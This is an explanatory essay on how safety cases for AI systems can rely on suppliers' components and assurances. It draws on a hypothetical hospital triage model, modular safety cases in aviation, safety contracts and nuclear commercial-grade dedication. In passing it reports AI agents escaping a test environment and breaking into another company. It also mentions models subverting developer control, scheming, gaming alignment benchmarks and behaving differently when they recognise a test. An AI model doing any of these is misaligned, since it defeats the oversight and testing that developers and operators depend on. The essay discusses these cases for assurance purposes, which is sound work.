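# Third-party components and assurances in AI safety cases

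## What is a safety case, and what do operators take from outside suppliers?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, usually before a major decision such as whether to build a system or put it into service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Before safety cases spread, assurance mostly meant following design rules, such as how thick to make a vessel wall or which type of valve to fit, and having an inspector sign off. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for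 frontier AI*, 2024). A safety case requires the company to argue that the system is safe enough, and reviewers presume it is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Few organisations build everything they use. A hospital buys its language model from a developer, and the developer buys data and tests from contractors. The operator, the organisation that uses a system and is responsible for its safety, then has to base its safety argument partly on suppliers' products and assurances. Engineers have long experience of doing this with pumps and aircraft parts, but very little with AI models.

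### A constructed example

A hypothetical hospital receives 1,000 patient messages a day, and a language model sorts each one into an urgent or a routine queue. The hospital bought the model from a model provider, a supplier that develops an AI model and offers it to others by remote access or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On a typical day, 20 of the messages are urgent. The hospital has decided that at most 1 in every 1,000 urgent messages may wrongly end up in the routine queue.

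The limit counts only urgent messages. The hospital receives 20 of these a day, so by allowing one miss per 1,000 it tolerates, on average, one miss every 50 days, or about seven a year. If the limit were one missed urgent message per 1,000 messages of any kind, the model could miss one every day, or 5% of urgent messages. A model that sent everything to the routine queue would miss every urgent message but still sort 98% of messages correctly, so the hospital can learn almost nothing about the risk it cares about from a provider's headline accuracy figure.

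### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues name four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In practice, an author starts with a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false. The hospital's top claim is that the model sends no more than 1 in 1,000 of this hospital's urgent messages to the routine queue.

The argument consists of smaller claims and the reasons why, together, they establish the top claim. The hospital might argue that the model missed few enough urgent messages in a test on last year's inbox, and that next year's inbox will be much the same. Evidence is whatever supports the smaller claims, such as the test results and a record of how clinicians decided which old messages had been urgent.

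An assumption is a condition that the argument depends on and the author takes as given. One assumption here is that the provider does not change the model after the test. Some assumptions come from the supplier. If the provider's figures hold only for messages in English, then English-only use is what engineers call an assumption of use, a condition the operator must meet for the supplier's safety claim to hold.

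A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to that claim. Suppose a nurse notices that the test contained hardly any messages from parents about infants. The numbers in the test report are still correct, but the step from the report to the top claim is now weaker, so the hospital has to strengthen that step or narrow the claim.

People who write safety cases are tempted to cite evidence for a claim without arguing why it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this in a published framework for AI, which uses evaluation evidence to support a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without explaining why that evidence is enough. They regard the explanation as a core part of the method. The hospital example supports their view, because the nurse could question the step only because someone had written it down.

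Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. They use an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests and a report from external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its failures. The assumptions include a buffer for the gains that users might get from a year of better prompting and surrounding software, or from further training. Once actual progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

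The developer normally writes the safety case, a separate reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides whether to proceed. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. AI companies have so far kept much of this in-house. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

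This division of labour presumes that whoever writes the case also built the system, which the hospital did not. The hospital has to write the case for its own inbox, because only it knows its patients and its queues, but someone else holds most of the knowledge about the model. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case must cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to decommissioning. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. They fault most AI safety cases for arguing from tests at the end. A buyer can hardly do anything else unless the supplier hands over the evidence from the earlier stages.

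Buhl and colleagues concede that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence either way on how well safety cases work. They add that most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but that critics have long accused them of giving false comfort. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms a decision already made.

### How far AI developers use them

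*Safety Cases* (2024), a report by Clymer and colleagues, was one of the first attempts to work out how a developer could use a safety case to justify deploying an advanced AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took up safety cases as a research agenda the same year. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. A framework is a company-wide policy, whereas a safety case concerns one system and requires more of the developer. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer whose framework sets capability thresholds has to argue that a system below those thresholds is safe enough, not just report that it stayed below them.

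In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI posted *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only that training stage, not deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

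OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. It also reported holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's own safety standards. These are real decisions, but seven weeks is a short time to reach a long-term goal, and what OpenAI now calls a safety case may be much looser than what a nuclear regulator would accept as one.

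Cotra (2026) wrote in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that AI companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. On 12 October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. The institute wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate requirements.

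Westover (2026) made the harshest and most recent of these judgements in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing on 30 November that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that companies under commercial pressure would carry on as before, now with a stamp of approval. His objection is strong against the proposal he was addressing, which would use safety cases to govern the pace of frontier development. It is weaker against the hospital's claim, which concerns one task, with an error that clinicians can define and count. The objection matters for the hospital's case only where that case relies on the provider's general claims about the model, such as the claim that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

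### Components and assurances

Operators take components and assurances from suppliers. A component is anything supplied that becomes part of the system or its testing, such as the hospital's language model or a data set that a developer buys for training. An assurance is a supplied statement that something has a safety property. Examples include an outside evaluator's report and the safety statements in a system card, the document a provider publishes to report its safety tests on a model.

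OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November 2026, announced assessments by four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing the assessments as "complementing our safety cases".

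Apollo's part, which Mowshowitz also quotes, shows what an assurance looks like in detail. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

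These claims are well-formed, and a safety case could use them almost unchanged. The terms of publication matter just as much to anyone relying on the result. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. A reader could therefore be told that some of the evidence for a conclusion is missing but have no way to check that evidence.

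Components and assurances fail in different ways, which is easy to overlook because they often arrive together, like a valve and its certificate. If the hospital's model fails, an urgent message lands in the wrong queue. If an evaluator withdraws its report after finding a bug in its test, the model sorts messages just as before, but the hospital has lost one of its reasons for trusting the model. Because nothing changes on the ward, the hospital may not find out unless somebody has the job of watching for withdrawn reports.

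### Two levels of reliance

The hospital builds on a developer's model and relies on the developer's statements about it. When the developer trains or tests a model, it is also an operator, responsible for what the model does during that work, and it has suppliers of its own.

Data is the most familiar of these supplies. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a hypothetical developer trains its model on web text from Common Crawl, an outside organisation. The September guidelines summarised by The Indian Express recommend cleaning training data with AI agents and checking its quality by hand.

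Contractors also build test environments, the simulated computers and tasks used to train or test a model. A faulty environment can produce a wrong score or give the model access to real systems. Computing is a less obvious case. OpenAI now contains its research models with sandboxes (closed-off software environments), virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If a developer rents its machines from a cloud company, that company provides part of such a barrier, and the developer's argument that the model cannot escape depends on the company's work. Finally, outside organisations such as Apollo and METR supply evaluations.

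The two levels are linked because the hospital cites the provider's system card, the card reports a test, and the test ran in an environment from a contractor whose name the hospital never learned. An error in that environment therefore affects the test result, the card and the hospital's safety case. Feakins and colleagues raise a related worry that writing separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training alone, can hide how the stages affect one another. The split between a provider and a hospital is greater because they are separate companies with their own lawyers and confidential information. Other industries manage such splits with safety contracts, which state the assumptions made about each part's surroundings and what that part must guarantee in return.

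### Why a model is harder to argue about than a valve

A valve's maker can explain why it holds, because its engineers know the alloy, calculate the stress, cut one sample open and put others under pressure until they burst. Nobody can yet calculate from a language model's weights how it will treat a message it has never seen, so a safety case must rely on test results for what theory can show about a valve. Those results are also harder to interpret, because, as Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. A valve also does one job within a stated range of pressure and temperature, whereas a language model accepts any text, and patients write about chest pain and parking in the same message. Finally, a valve changes only through wear once the plant has fitted it, but a provider that offers its model by remote access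 can alter it overnight without the hospital doing anything. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, contrasts this with operating systems, where each component normally has a hash value, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Tang writes that no outsider can yet confirm that the AI system people are using is the one the inspectors tested.

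## How is a supplier's safety argument joined to the operator's?

The hospital writes the top of its safety argument, but the model provider holds most of the material for the lower parts. Aircraft engineers have dealt with similar splits by writing modular safety cases, which contain a separate argument for each part of a system and a record of how each argument depends on the others. If the record is good enough, an engineer can replace one part's argument without rewriting the rest.

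### Splitting a safety case into modules

In older aircraft, each system, such as navigation or engine control, had its own computer. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computing platform, and engineers can rearrange them during the aircraft's life. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, explained that a traditional safety case suits such platforms poorly because it covers only one fixed arrangement. Every rearrangement needs a new case, and arguing for all possible arrangements in advance is too expensive for all but the smallest systems.

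Engineers often draw safety arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language in which each claim is a box that branches into smaller claims and finally into evidence. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* describes how to extend the notation to several linked diagrams, called modules. The main addition is the "away goal", a claim that an author uses in one module but supports in another. For example, a top-level argument that deals with three functions one at a time works only if the functions are independent, so the author cites an independence claim that another module supports. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, the evidence and context behind them, and everything it needs from elsewhere.

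According to Bate and Kelly, an engineer joins two modules by matching a claim that one module needs to a claim that the other supports. The engineer then checks that the modules' evidence and context are consistent, and that every cross-reference points to something that exists. Checking consistency is the hardest step. For example, one module's fault analysis may treat two parts as independent, while the other module's model of the system shows that they depend on each other. The engineer records a successful match as a contract. A module can later be replaced without changing the other arguments, as long as the new module keeps to that contract.

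The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, tried the method on an aircraft system in 2006 with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that Kelly's contract format worked poorly in practice. He had proposed a table that paired the claims needed with the claims supplied. The table had no place to explain why one claim supports the other, and the diagrams didn't show that a contract existed. The group proposed writing each contract as a small GSN argument of its own.

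Their example shows how a table can omit a limit on a claim. An application needs the claim that the computer's architecture prevents unwanted communication between applications. The architecture's module offers a claim about partitioning, meaning that the computer isolates applications from one another, but a note lower in the module restricts the supporting argument to two partitions, p and q. An engineer who compared only the top-level claims would think that this isolation also protected an application in a third partition. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to search the supplier's whole argument for such limits and copy them into the contract.

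Fenn and colleagues also stopped expecting two companies to describe their context in matching terms. The architecture's engineers may refer to operating-system modes that the application's engineers have never heard of. Instead, the integrator has to show that the supplied claim is good enough in the setting where the application needs it, and that both sets of conditions can be true at once. The group regarded this as a complex problem that needed more work. They were still trying out the new contracts when they published, so the paper provides stronger evidence against the tables than for the contracts that replaced them.

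### The logic of a safety contract

A safety contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about the component. The argument for the whole system then has three steps:

1. The supplier shows that A implies G.
2. The operator shows that its setting satisfies A.
3. The operator shows that G, together with its own measures M, implies the system's safety requirement R.

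If S describes the operator's setting, the steps are A ⇒ G, S ⇒ A and (G ∧ M) ⇒ R. Together they give (S ∧ M) ⇒ R, which means the system meets its requirement in this setting with these measures in place. If A is false, the supplier's statement, A ⇒ G, is still true but implies nothing about G, so the system can be unsafe even though the supplier made no mistake.

Researchers have begun to write such contracts for AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends the wrong limit, the agent can pay out too much without breaking its contract.

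Formally, the contract is a triple (V, A, G). V is a set of basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the agent issued a refund". A and G are formulas in temporal logic, which can express rules such as "whenever a request arrives, a response eventually follows". Each formula specifies which sequences of tool calls satisfy it, so a monitor can check the contract while the agent runs. The monitor can check only properties that show up in the tool calls. At the hospital, it could confirm that every message went into a queue, but not that the messages in the routine queue were routine.

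### How industry writes assumptions down

Car makers use the term "safety element out of context", from the standard ISO 26262, for a part that its supplier developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier has to imagine a vehicle and write down its assumptions. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline* sets out how one open-source project does this for a car software platform. The project derives its requirements from assumptions about use, context and external interfaces, and the integrator must validate those assumptions in the target application. The project also provides a safety manual with instructions for safe use, and integration tests that it has already run on reference hardware. Because it has no vehicles of its own, it uses each manual to ask users to report faults from the field. The project does not plan to produce a finished safety case, so the integrator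 has to write one.

In industrial control, under the standard IEC 61508, a supplier's safety manual likewise states the conditions for using a component. Rail engineers working to EN 50129 call these safety-related application conditions. Kelly describes the 1998 version of that standard, in which one of the six parts of a safety case covers related safety cases. That part lists the other cases that the argument depends on and gives evidence that the system meets their conditions. The standard distinguishes cases for a generic product, for a class of applications and for one specific application. The case for a re-signalling scheme might cite a case for using a points machine at a certain type of junction, which in turn cites a case for the machine itself.

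Kelly also describes vendors who sell a "certification pack" of raw evidence with their product and leave the argument to the buyer. He compares this to handing a house buyer the building materials. Many buyers would prefer ready-made arguments about the component that they can fit into their own safety case. AI customers seem to be in the same position. After a trial with a fictional robotics company, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which frontier developers do not currently provide.

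Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, work through an example in which a reader can follow a single assumption from supplier to integrator. Their system, inspired by a real one, shows the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. A driver who trusts a wrong gauge may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control once the engine stops. One software component, the sensor reader, converts a signal from the tank into a percentage:

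level = 100 × (sample − empty) / (full − empty)

The component rounds the result down and keeps it between 0 and 100. The component's first listed assumption is that a float-type fuel sensor feeds a converter with a resolution of at least 8 bits and a rate of at least 10 kilohertz.

An integrator who wants to use this component in a diesel truck checks the sensor and the converter in the truck's parts list, finds that both comply, and records the result in the truck's safety case. The same check fails for a version that runs on liquefied petroleum gas, because gas needs a different type of sensor. The guarantee does not cover that version, so the integrator has to choose another component or produce new evidence. Because the supplier wrote the assumption down, the integrator can find the problem in the parts list before a truck breaks down.

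### A contract for the hospital's model

Suppose that the provider is willing to guarantee only that the model sends at most 1 in 200 urgent messages to the routine queue. The hospital's limit is 1 in 1,000, so it cannot rely on the model alone. It adds a keyword filter, which searches the routine queue for terms such as "chest pain" and moves any match to the urgent queue. The contract might look like this:

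| Clause | Content | How the hospital can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | Every message is in English. | Detect the language of each message and give the others to a nurse. |
| Assumption 2 | The hospital uses the provider's instructions to the model unchanged and submits one message at a time. | Inspect its own software. |
| Assumption 3 | The model that answers is the version that the provider tested. | It cannot. It sees only the version name that the provider reports. |
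| Guarantee | The model sends at most 1 in 200 urgent messages to the routine queue. | Test the model on its own old messages. |

The hospital's limit is the requirement R. Its own measure M is the filter, which has to catch at least four in five of the urgent messages that the model misses. The combined miss rate is then at most 1/200 × 1/5 = 1/1,000, so the third step of the argument holds. Without the filter, the hospital could miss one urgent message every ten days instead of every 50.

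Assumption 3 is the weak point, because the hospital uses the model remotely and cannot check its fingerprint. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons traditional safety-case logic is not enough for AI.

The assumption also belongs in the provider's guarantee. An operator is supposed to make the contract's assumptions true, but only the provider controls which version runs. The hospital should therefore ask the provider to promise to keep the tested version running and to announce any change. The hospital would still be unable to check, but the provider would be responsible for an unannounced change.

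### How the join fails

The simplest failure occurs when the operator does not meet an assumption. The fuel gauge needs the readings for an empty and a full tank. If these are 20 and 220, a reading of 70 means the tank is 25% full. If an integrator copies the full-tank value from a smaller truck, say 120, the gauge shows 50% instead. At the hospital, a message in Spanish breaks Assumption 1. In both cases somebody wrote the condition down, so a careful integrator can catch the error.

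An integrator cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, cite Ariane 501, the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its designers reused subsystems unchanged and therefore tested them little, overlooking the change of processing platform and the way the subsystems interacted with the rest of the rocket. Graydon and Bate argue that no method can guarantee a complete list of assumptions, because developers cannot reliably name everything their software depends on and a formal model may oversimplify the world. So an integrator who has confirmed every listed assumption still has to look for others.

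AI developers also leave such gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of its own. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The argument was for "internal deployment", but they found no full account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. An operator could not derive a usable A from this description.

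A guarantee can also be true but cover the wrong property. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) discusses agents whose compliance with a contract can be proved mathematically. A proof that a recorded payment stayed within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees. The hospital could have the same problem with the word "urgent". Suppose the provider counted only messages that called for an ambulance as urgent, while the hospital also counts a parent's question about an infant's fever. The model could then meet the guarantee and still send every such question to the routine queue.

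Finally, two parts that each work as promised can still fail together. The hospital's arithmetic holds only if the filter catches four in five of the urgent messages *that the model misses*, which is harder than catching four in five urgent messages overall. A message such as "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me" may get past both. If the filter catches only three in five of the model's misses, one urgent message in 500 stays in the routine queue, twice the limit.

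Two recent papers prove versions of this point for AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, constructs a case in which one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden capability requires both. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can reach the forbidden capability. Spera acknowledges that this effect was already known in computer security, where attackers have long combined harmless permissions. He also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that such steps are common, but he did not measure how often they are dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on his method for detecting these steps, so there is some reason to wait for others to repeat the count.

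The proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses two kinds of agent. Each agent of one kind is safe with every agent of the other kind except its own match. Any list of approved agents therefore either allows a dangerous pair or excludes a harmless one. An operator that connects agents from several suppliers has to examine the combination, however good the individual certificates are.

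Kelly's answer is to include an argument about interactions in at least one module. He also warns that safety objectives can be missed when each module's author thinks the other has dealt with them. At the hospital, that could easily happen with outages. The provider's contract covers how the model sorts messages, and the hospital's case covers what staff do with the two queues. Unless someone takes responsibility for messages that arrive while the provider's service is down, they end up in neither queue.

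### Does safety evidence transfer?

Companies have a strong financial reason to reuse a supplier's evidence. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016), in *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, cite estimates that verification costs more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 for highly critical software. Graydon and Bate (2014) argue that much of this evidence applies to only one system, because whether a component is dangerous depends on what surrounds it. Their example is fuel-level software, which has no mass or energy and becomes a hazard only when it misinforms the driver of a large vehicle. A supplier's safety contract is thus a guess about what future customers will need. Even test results may not carry over, since the same source code has to be retested when it is compiled for another chip.

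The objection is stronger for language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' workflows all shape a model's behaviour, so nobody can assess its safety properties apart from them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) dismisses claims about safe component performance without a context of use as "merely technical artifice". That criticism is fair when a provider simply calls a model safe. A contract is conditional, however, so it can meet the criticism if its assumptions describe the context well enough. The sensor reader's supplier needed only three short assumptions about the platform, but even a much longer list could not describe everything that patients might write to a hospital.

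Graydon and Bate propose separating evidence that transfers from evidence that does not. A supplier can show once that its test plan covers certain requirements, and an assessor need not repeat that work. The test results go into a second argument, which each integrator completes by running the tests. Every contract also carries a note on how much confidence it deserves. The sensor reader's running time of one millisecond, for example, is "informative only", because it depends on the chip, the compiler and their settings. The hospital could treat the provider's figure of 1 in 200 the same way, using it to help choose a model. Its safety case still needs a result from the hospital's own inbox.

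Šljivo and colleagues instead divide the assumptions into strong and weak. Strong assumptions, such as a minimum amount of memory, must hold wherever the component is used. Weak assumptions apply only in particular contexts, where they support further guarantees, such as a running time on a named processor. A supplier can therefore make precise promises to some customers without making them to all. This works best when there are a few distinct kinds of context, as there are with processors. For claims that almost match, Conmy and Bate add argument contracts, in which the integrator explains why the supplier's claim is close enough to what the system needs. They note that ISO 26262 includes an instruction for integrators to manage mismatched assumptions but no method for doing so.

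Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* tries to automate the joining of safety arguments for AI systems. Its Composable Assurance Framework stores each safety claim as a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. The evidence field includes a fingerprint of the exact model or data set, so the record cannot be applied to a new version unnoticed. Software then uses rules to calculate claims about the whole system from claims about its parts, and compares the results with a safety policy.

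Zhao's case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents are 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The framework computes a weighted average accuracy of 92%. After release, a monitor detects a rise in the chatbot's factual error rate from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so engineers receive an alert. Because the rate is also above 4%, the software restores the previous version.

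This shows how the records fit together, but it is weak evidence that the framework makes a system safer. Zhao calls the study a proof of concept and reports no measurements from his prototype. In the abstract, he promises a demonstration of blocked deployments, but in the case study the faulty system reaches users before the framework withdraws it.

Some of the rules are doubtful as well. If users ask mainly about the new documents, the accuracy they get is close to 80%, not 92%. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and the first fails on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%, the pair's score is 0.4. Zhao also bases the claim that the chatbot is truthful on accurate data and good retrieval, but a chatbot can find the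 right document and still misreport it.

The record format is more useful to the hospital than the rules are. If a provider published its miss rate in this format, with the test conditions and a fingerprint of the tested model, it would supply much of A and G in a form that the hospital's software could compare with its own settings. Someone would still have to argue that the figures combine in the way a rule specifies, and the six fields, like Kelly's tables, have no room for that argument.

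## How do other safety-critical industries accept bought-in parts, and could an AI model pass?

A safety contract records what a supplier promises, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it. Nuclear plants, medical devices, aircraft and cars all contain parts made for a wider market, and each industry has rules on what a buyer must do before relying on one. The rules differ most in how far a buyer may trust a supplier's paperwork or a part's record elsewhere. They were written mostly with relays and operating systems in mind, but the hospital can still check its language model against them to see where it fails.

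### Commercial-grade dedication in nuclear plants

For a safety role, an American nuclear plant can either buy a part designed and made under the strict quality assurance programme in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, or buy an ordinary commercial part and put it through an acceptance process called dedication. *§ 21.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, treats a dedicated part as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

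Suppose a plant wants an ordinary industrial relay to start a cooling pump when the main power supply fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, describes the work in the NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*:

1. Engineers establish the relay's safety function and the conditions in which it has to perform it, including earthquakes if the plant's design takes them into account.
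2. They read the vendor's technical data and the industry's operating experience and, where necessary, analyse how the relay could fail.
3. They choose its critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance of the safety function once someone has verified them.
4. They set a pass mark for each characteristic and choose a way to verify it.
5. They carry out the checks and keep a file that an auditor can follow.

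The relay's critical characteristics include the voltage at which it switches but not the colour of its casing. The NRC expects engineers to verify only the design requirements that bear directly on the safety function. Much of the engineers' judgement therefore goes into choosing which requirements to verify, and they have to write down their reasons.

A guideline from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, set out four ways to verify a characteristic of a part. The first is to test or inspect the part after delivery. A buyer need not test every piece if the supplier can show that a batch is uniform. For example, if every piece of steel is marked with the number of the melt it came from, the buyer can test one piece to destruction and apply the result to the others from that melt.

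A second option is to survey the supplier. The buyer's auditors visit the factory, read the procedures that control a particular characteristic of the part and watch staff follow them. If the controls are good enough, the buyer makes them a condition of the purchase order. A general finding that the factory is well run does not count, and the buyer must repeat the survey often enough to know that the controls still work. Plants can share surveys, but each plant must check that the shared report covers the characteristics its application needs.

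The buyer can also send an inspector to watch the work at the supplier's site. This suits features that nobody can check once the part is finished, such as a weld that another layer of metal will cover. The supplier stops at agreed hold points, and the part does not leave until the inspector releases it.

The fourth method uses the performance record of the part or its supplier. The NRC wants buyers to combine this with at least one other method. It also warns against relying on industry-wide performance alone unless the data apply directly to the critical characteristics and the intended safety use. For example, a relay's ten-year record in factories may not show how it behaves in an earthquake. If the manufacturer changed a material in year nine, much of that record describes the earlier version.

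The NRC also considers it insufficient to check a part's number and certificates on arrival. A buyer may use a manufacturer's certificate as evidence only after tracing the part to that manufacturer and verifying that the manufacturer's quality controls cover what the certificate states.

Whoever dedicates the part, whether the plant, the manufacturer or a third party, takes on continuing duties to evaluate departures from the specification, report defects and keep records. One buyer asked the NRC (2009) about a software supplier that claimed to comply with Appendix B but refused the reporting duties in Part 21, partly because it could not evaluate how customers used its software. The NRC replied that such a supplier could not supply the software as a safety-related component. A model provider could truthfully make the same objection, since it does not know what each customer does with its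 model. Under the nuclear rules, the buyer would then have to dedicate the model or find someone else to do it.

### The hospital's model under dedication

The hospital can complete the first steps easily. The model's safety function is to keep urgent messages out of the routine queue, and its critical characteristics include the share of urgent messages it misses and the time it takes to answer. The hospital might add that the model must resist instructions hidden in a message and must remain the version the hospital tested.

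The regulation calls for the buyer or a third party to verify a part after delivery, but a model served by remote access is never delivered to the buyer. The NRC's procedure also covers services, and its treatment of calibration and testing laboratories may be the nearest precedent. A plant may rely on a laboratory's accreditation instead of doing its own survey of the laboratory, provided that an accreditation body has assessed the laboratory on site within the past 48 months. The purchase order must forbid subcontracting and require the laboratory to report anything that threatens its accredited scope. The buyer must still carry out its own technical evaluation and identify the critical characteristics, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association (NEI, 2020).

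The hospital could ask a model provider for similar terms, including notice of changes. The accreditation is harder to copy. A laboratory's published scope lists the tests it can perform, with their methods and tolerances, but a certificate that a model is "safe for health care" would not include these details.

Tests after delivery transfer best to AI models, because the hospital can run the model on its own old messages and count the misses. A model is easier to test than steel in one respect, because copies of the same weights are identical and the hospital need not worry that it tested an unusually good one. However, the messages vary. A buyer can generalise from one destructive test to other steel from the same uniform melt, but a correct answer about chest pain doesn't show that the model will answer correctly about a feverish infant. The hospital therefore has to test the model on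 a sample of messages that resembles those it will receive.

A survey would require the provider to open its development and release controls to the hospital's auditors. Few hospitals have the bargaining power or staff for this, so a group of hospitals would do better to commission one survey together, as nuclear plants do. Verification at the source could work for the provider's tests, because an inspector could watch the provider run them on the exact version it will serve. It is less useful for training, which the provider finished before the hospital became a customer. Even an inspector who had watched the training would not have known which changes to the weights were defects.

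Under the regulation, a part also cannot count as commercial grade if its maker has to catch defects through inspections during manufacture, because at least one critical characteristic is then impossible to verify. Whether a language model can count as commercial grade depends on what the operator needs from it. The hospital can test the finished model to measure its miss rate on ordinary messages, but no accepted test can rule out that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Dedication is therefore not enough if the hospital's safety case needs to rule that out.

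A remotely served model, as providers normally sell it, therefore fails dedication, mainly because the buyer cannot confirm that the version in use is the one that was tested. A downloaded model with a fixed file fingerprint, running on the hospital's own machines, would pass that check. It might then qualify for a narrow function that the hospital can test thoroughly and back up with other safeguards.

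There is some precedent for dedicating software. Another EPRI guideline applies the method to commercial programs that engineers use for design and analysis, as distinct from software built into the plant. The NRC reviewed how its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides apply to AI, and reported in October 2024 that the framework was generally sufficient, though clarification might help in some areas, including procurement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the guides on buying software for safety-related uses were adequate for AI but might need complementary guidance. The rules can therefore accommodate AI in principle, but a particular model might still not satisfy them. In May 2026, the NRC published a solicitation for a contractor to identify cybersecurity risks and gaps in guidance, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation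 in nuclear plants* (2026).

The nuclear rules may also become looser. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. It would match quality requirements to each part's contribution to risk and, where appropriate, end the NRC's own oversight of suppliers. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Matching requirements to risk would suit AI, because a model that drafts replies about parking needs less scrutiny than one that sorts urgent messages. Ending oversight of suppliers would suit it less well, because assurance would then depend more on the buyer's own checks, and a model's buyer can check relatively little.

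### The intelligent customer

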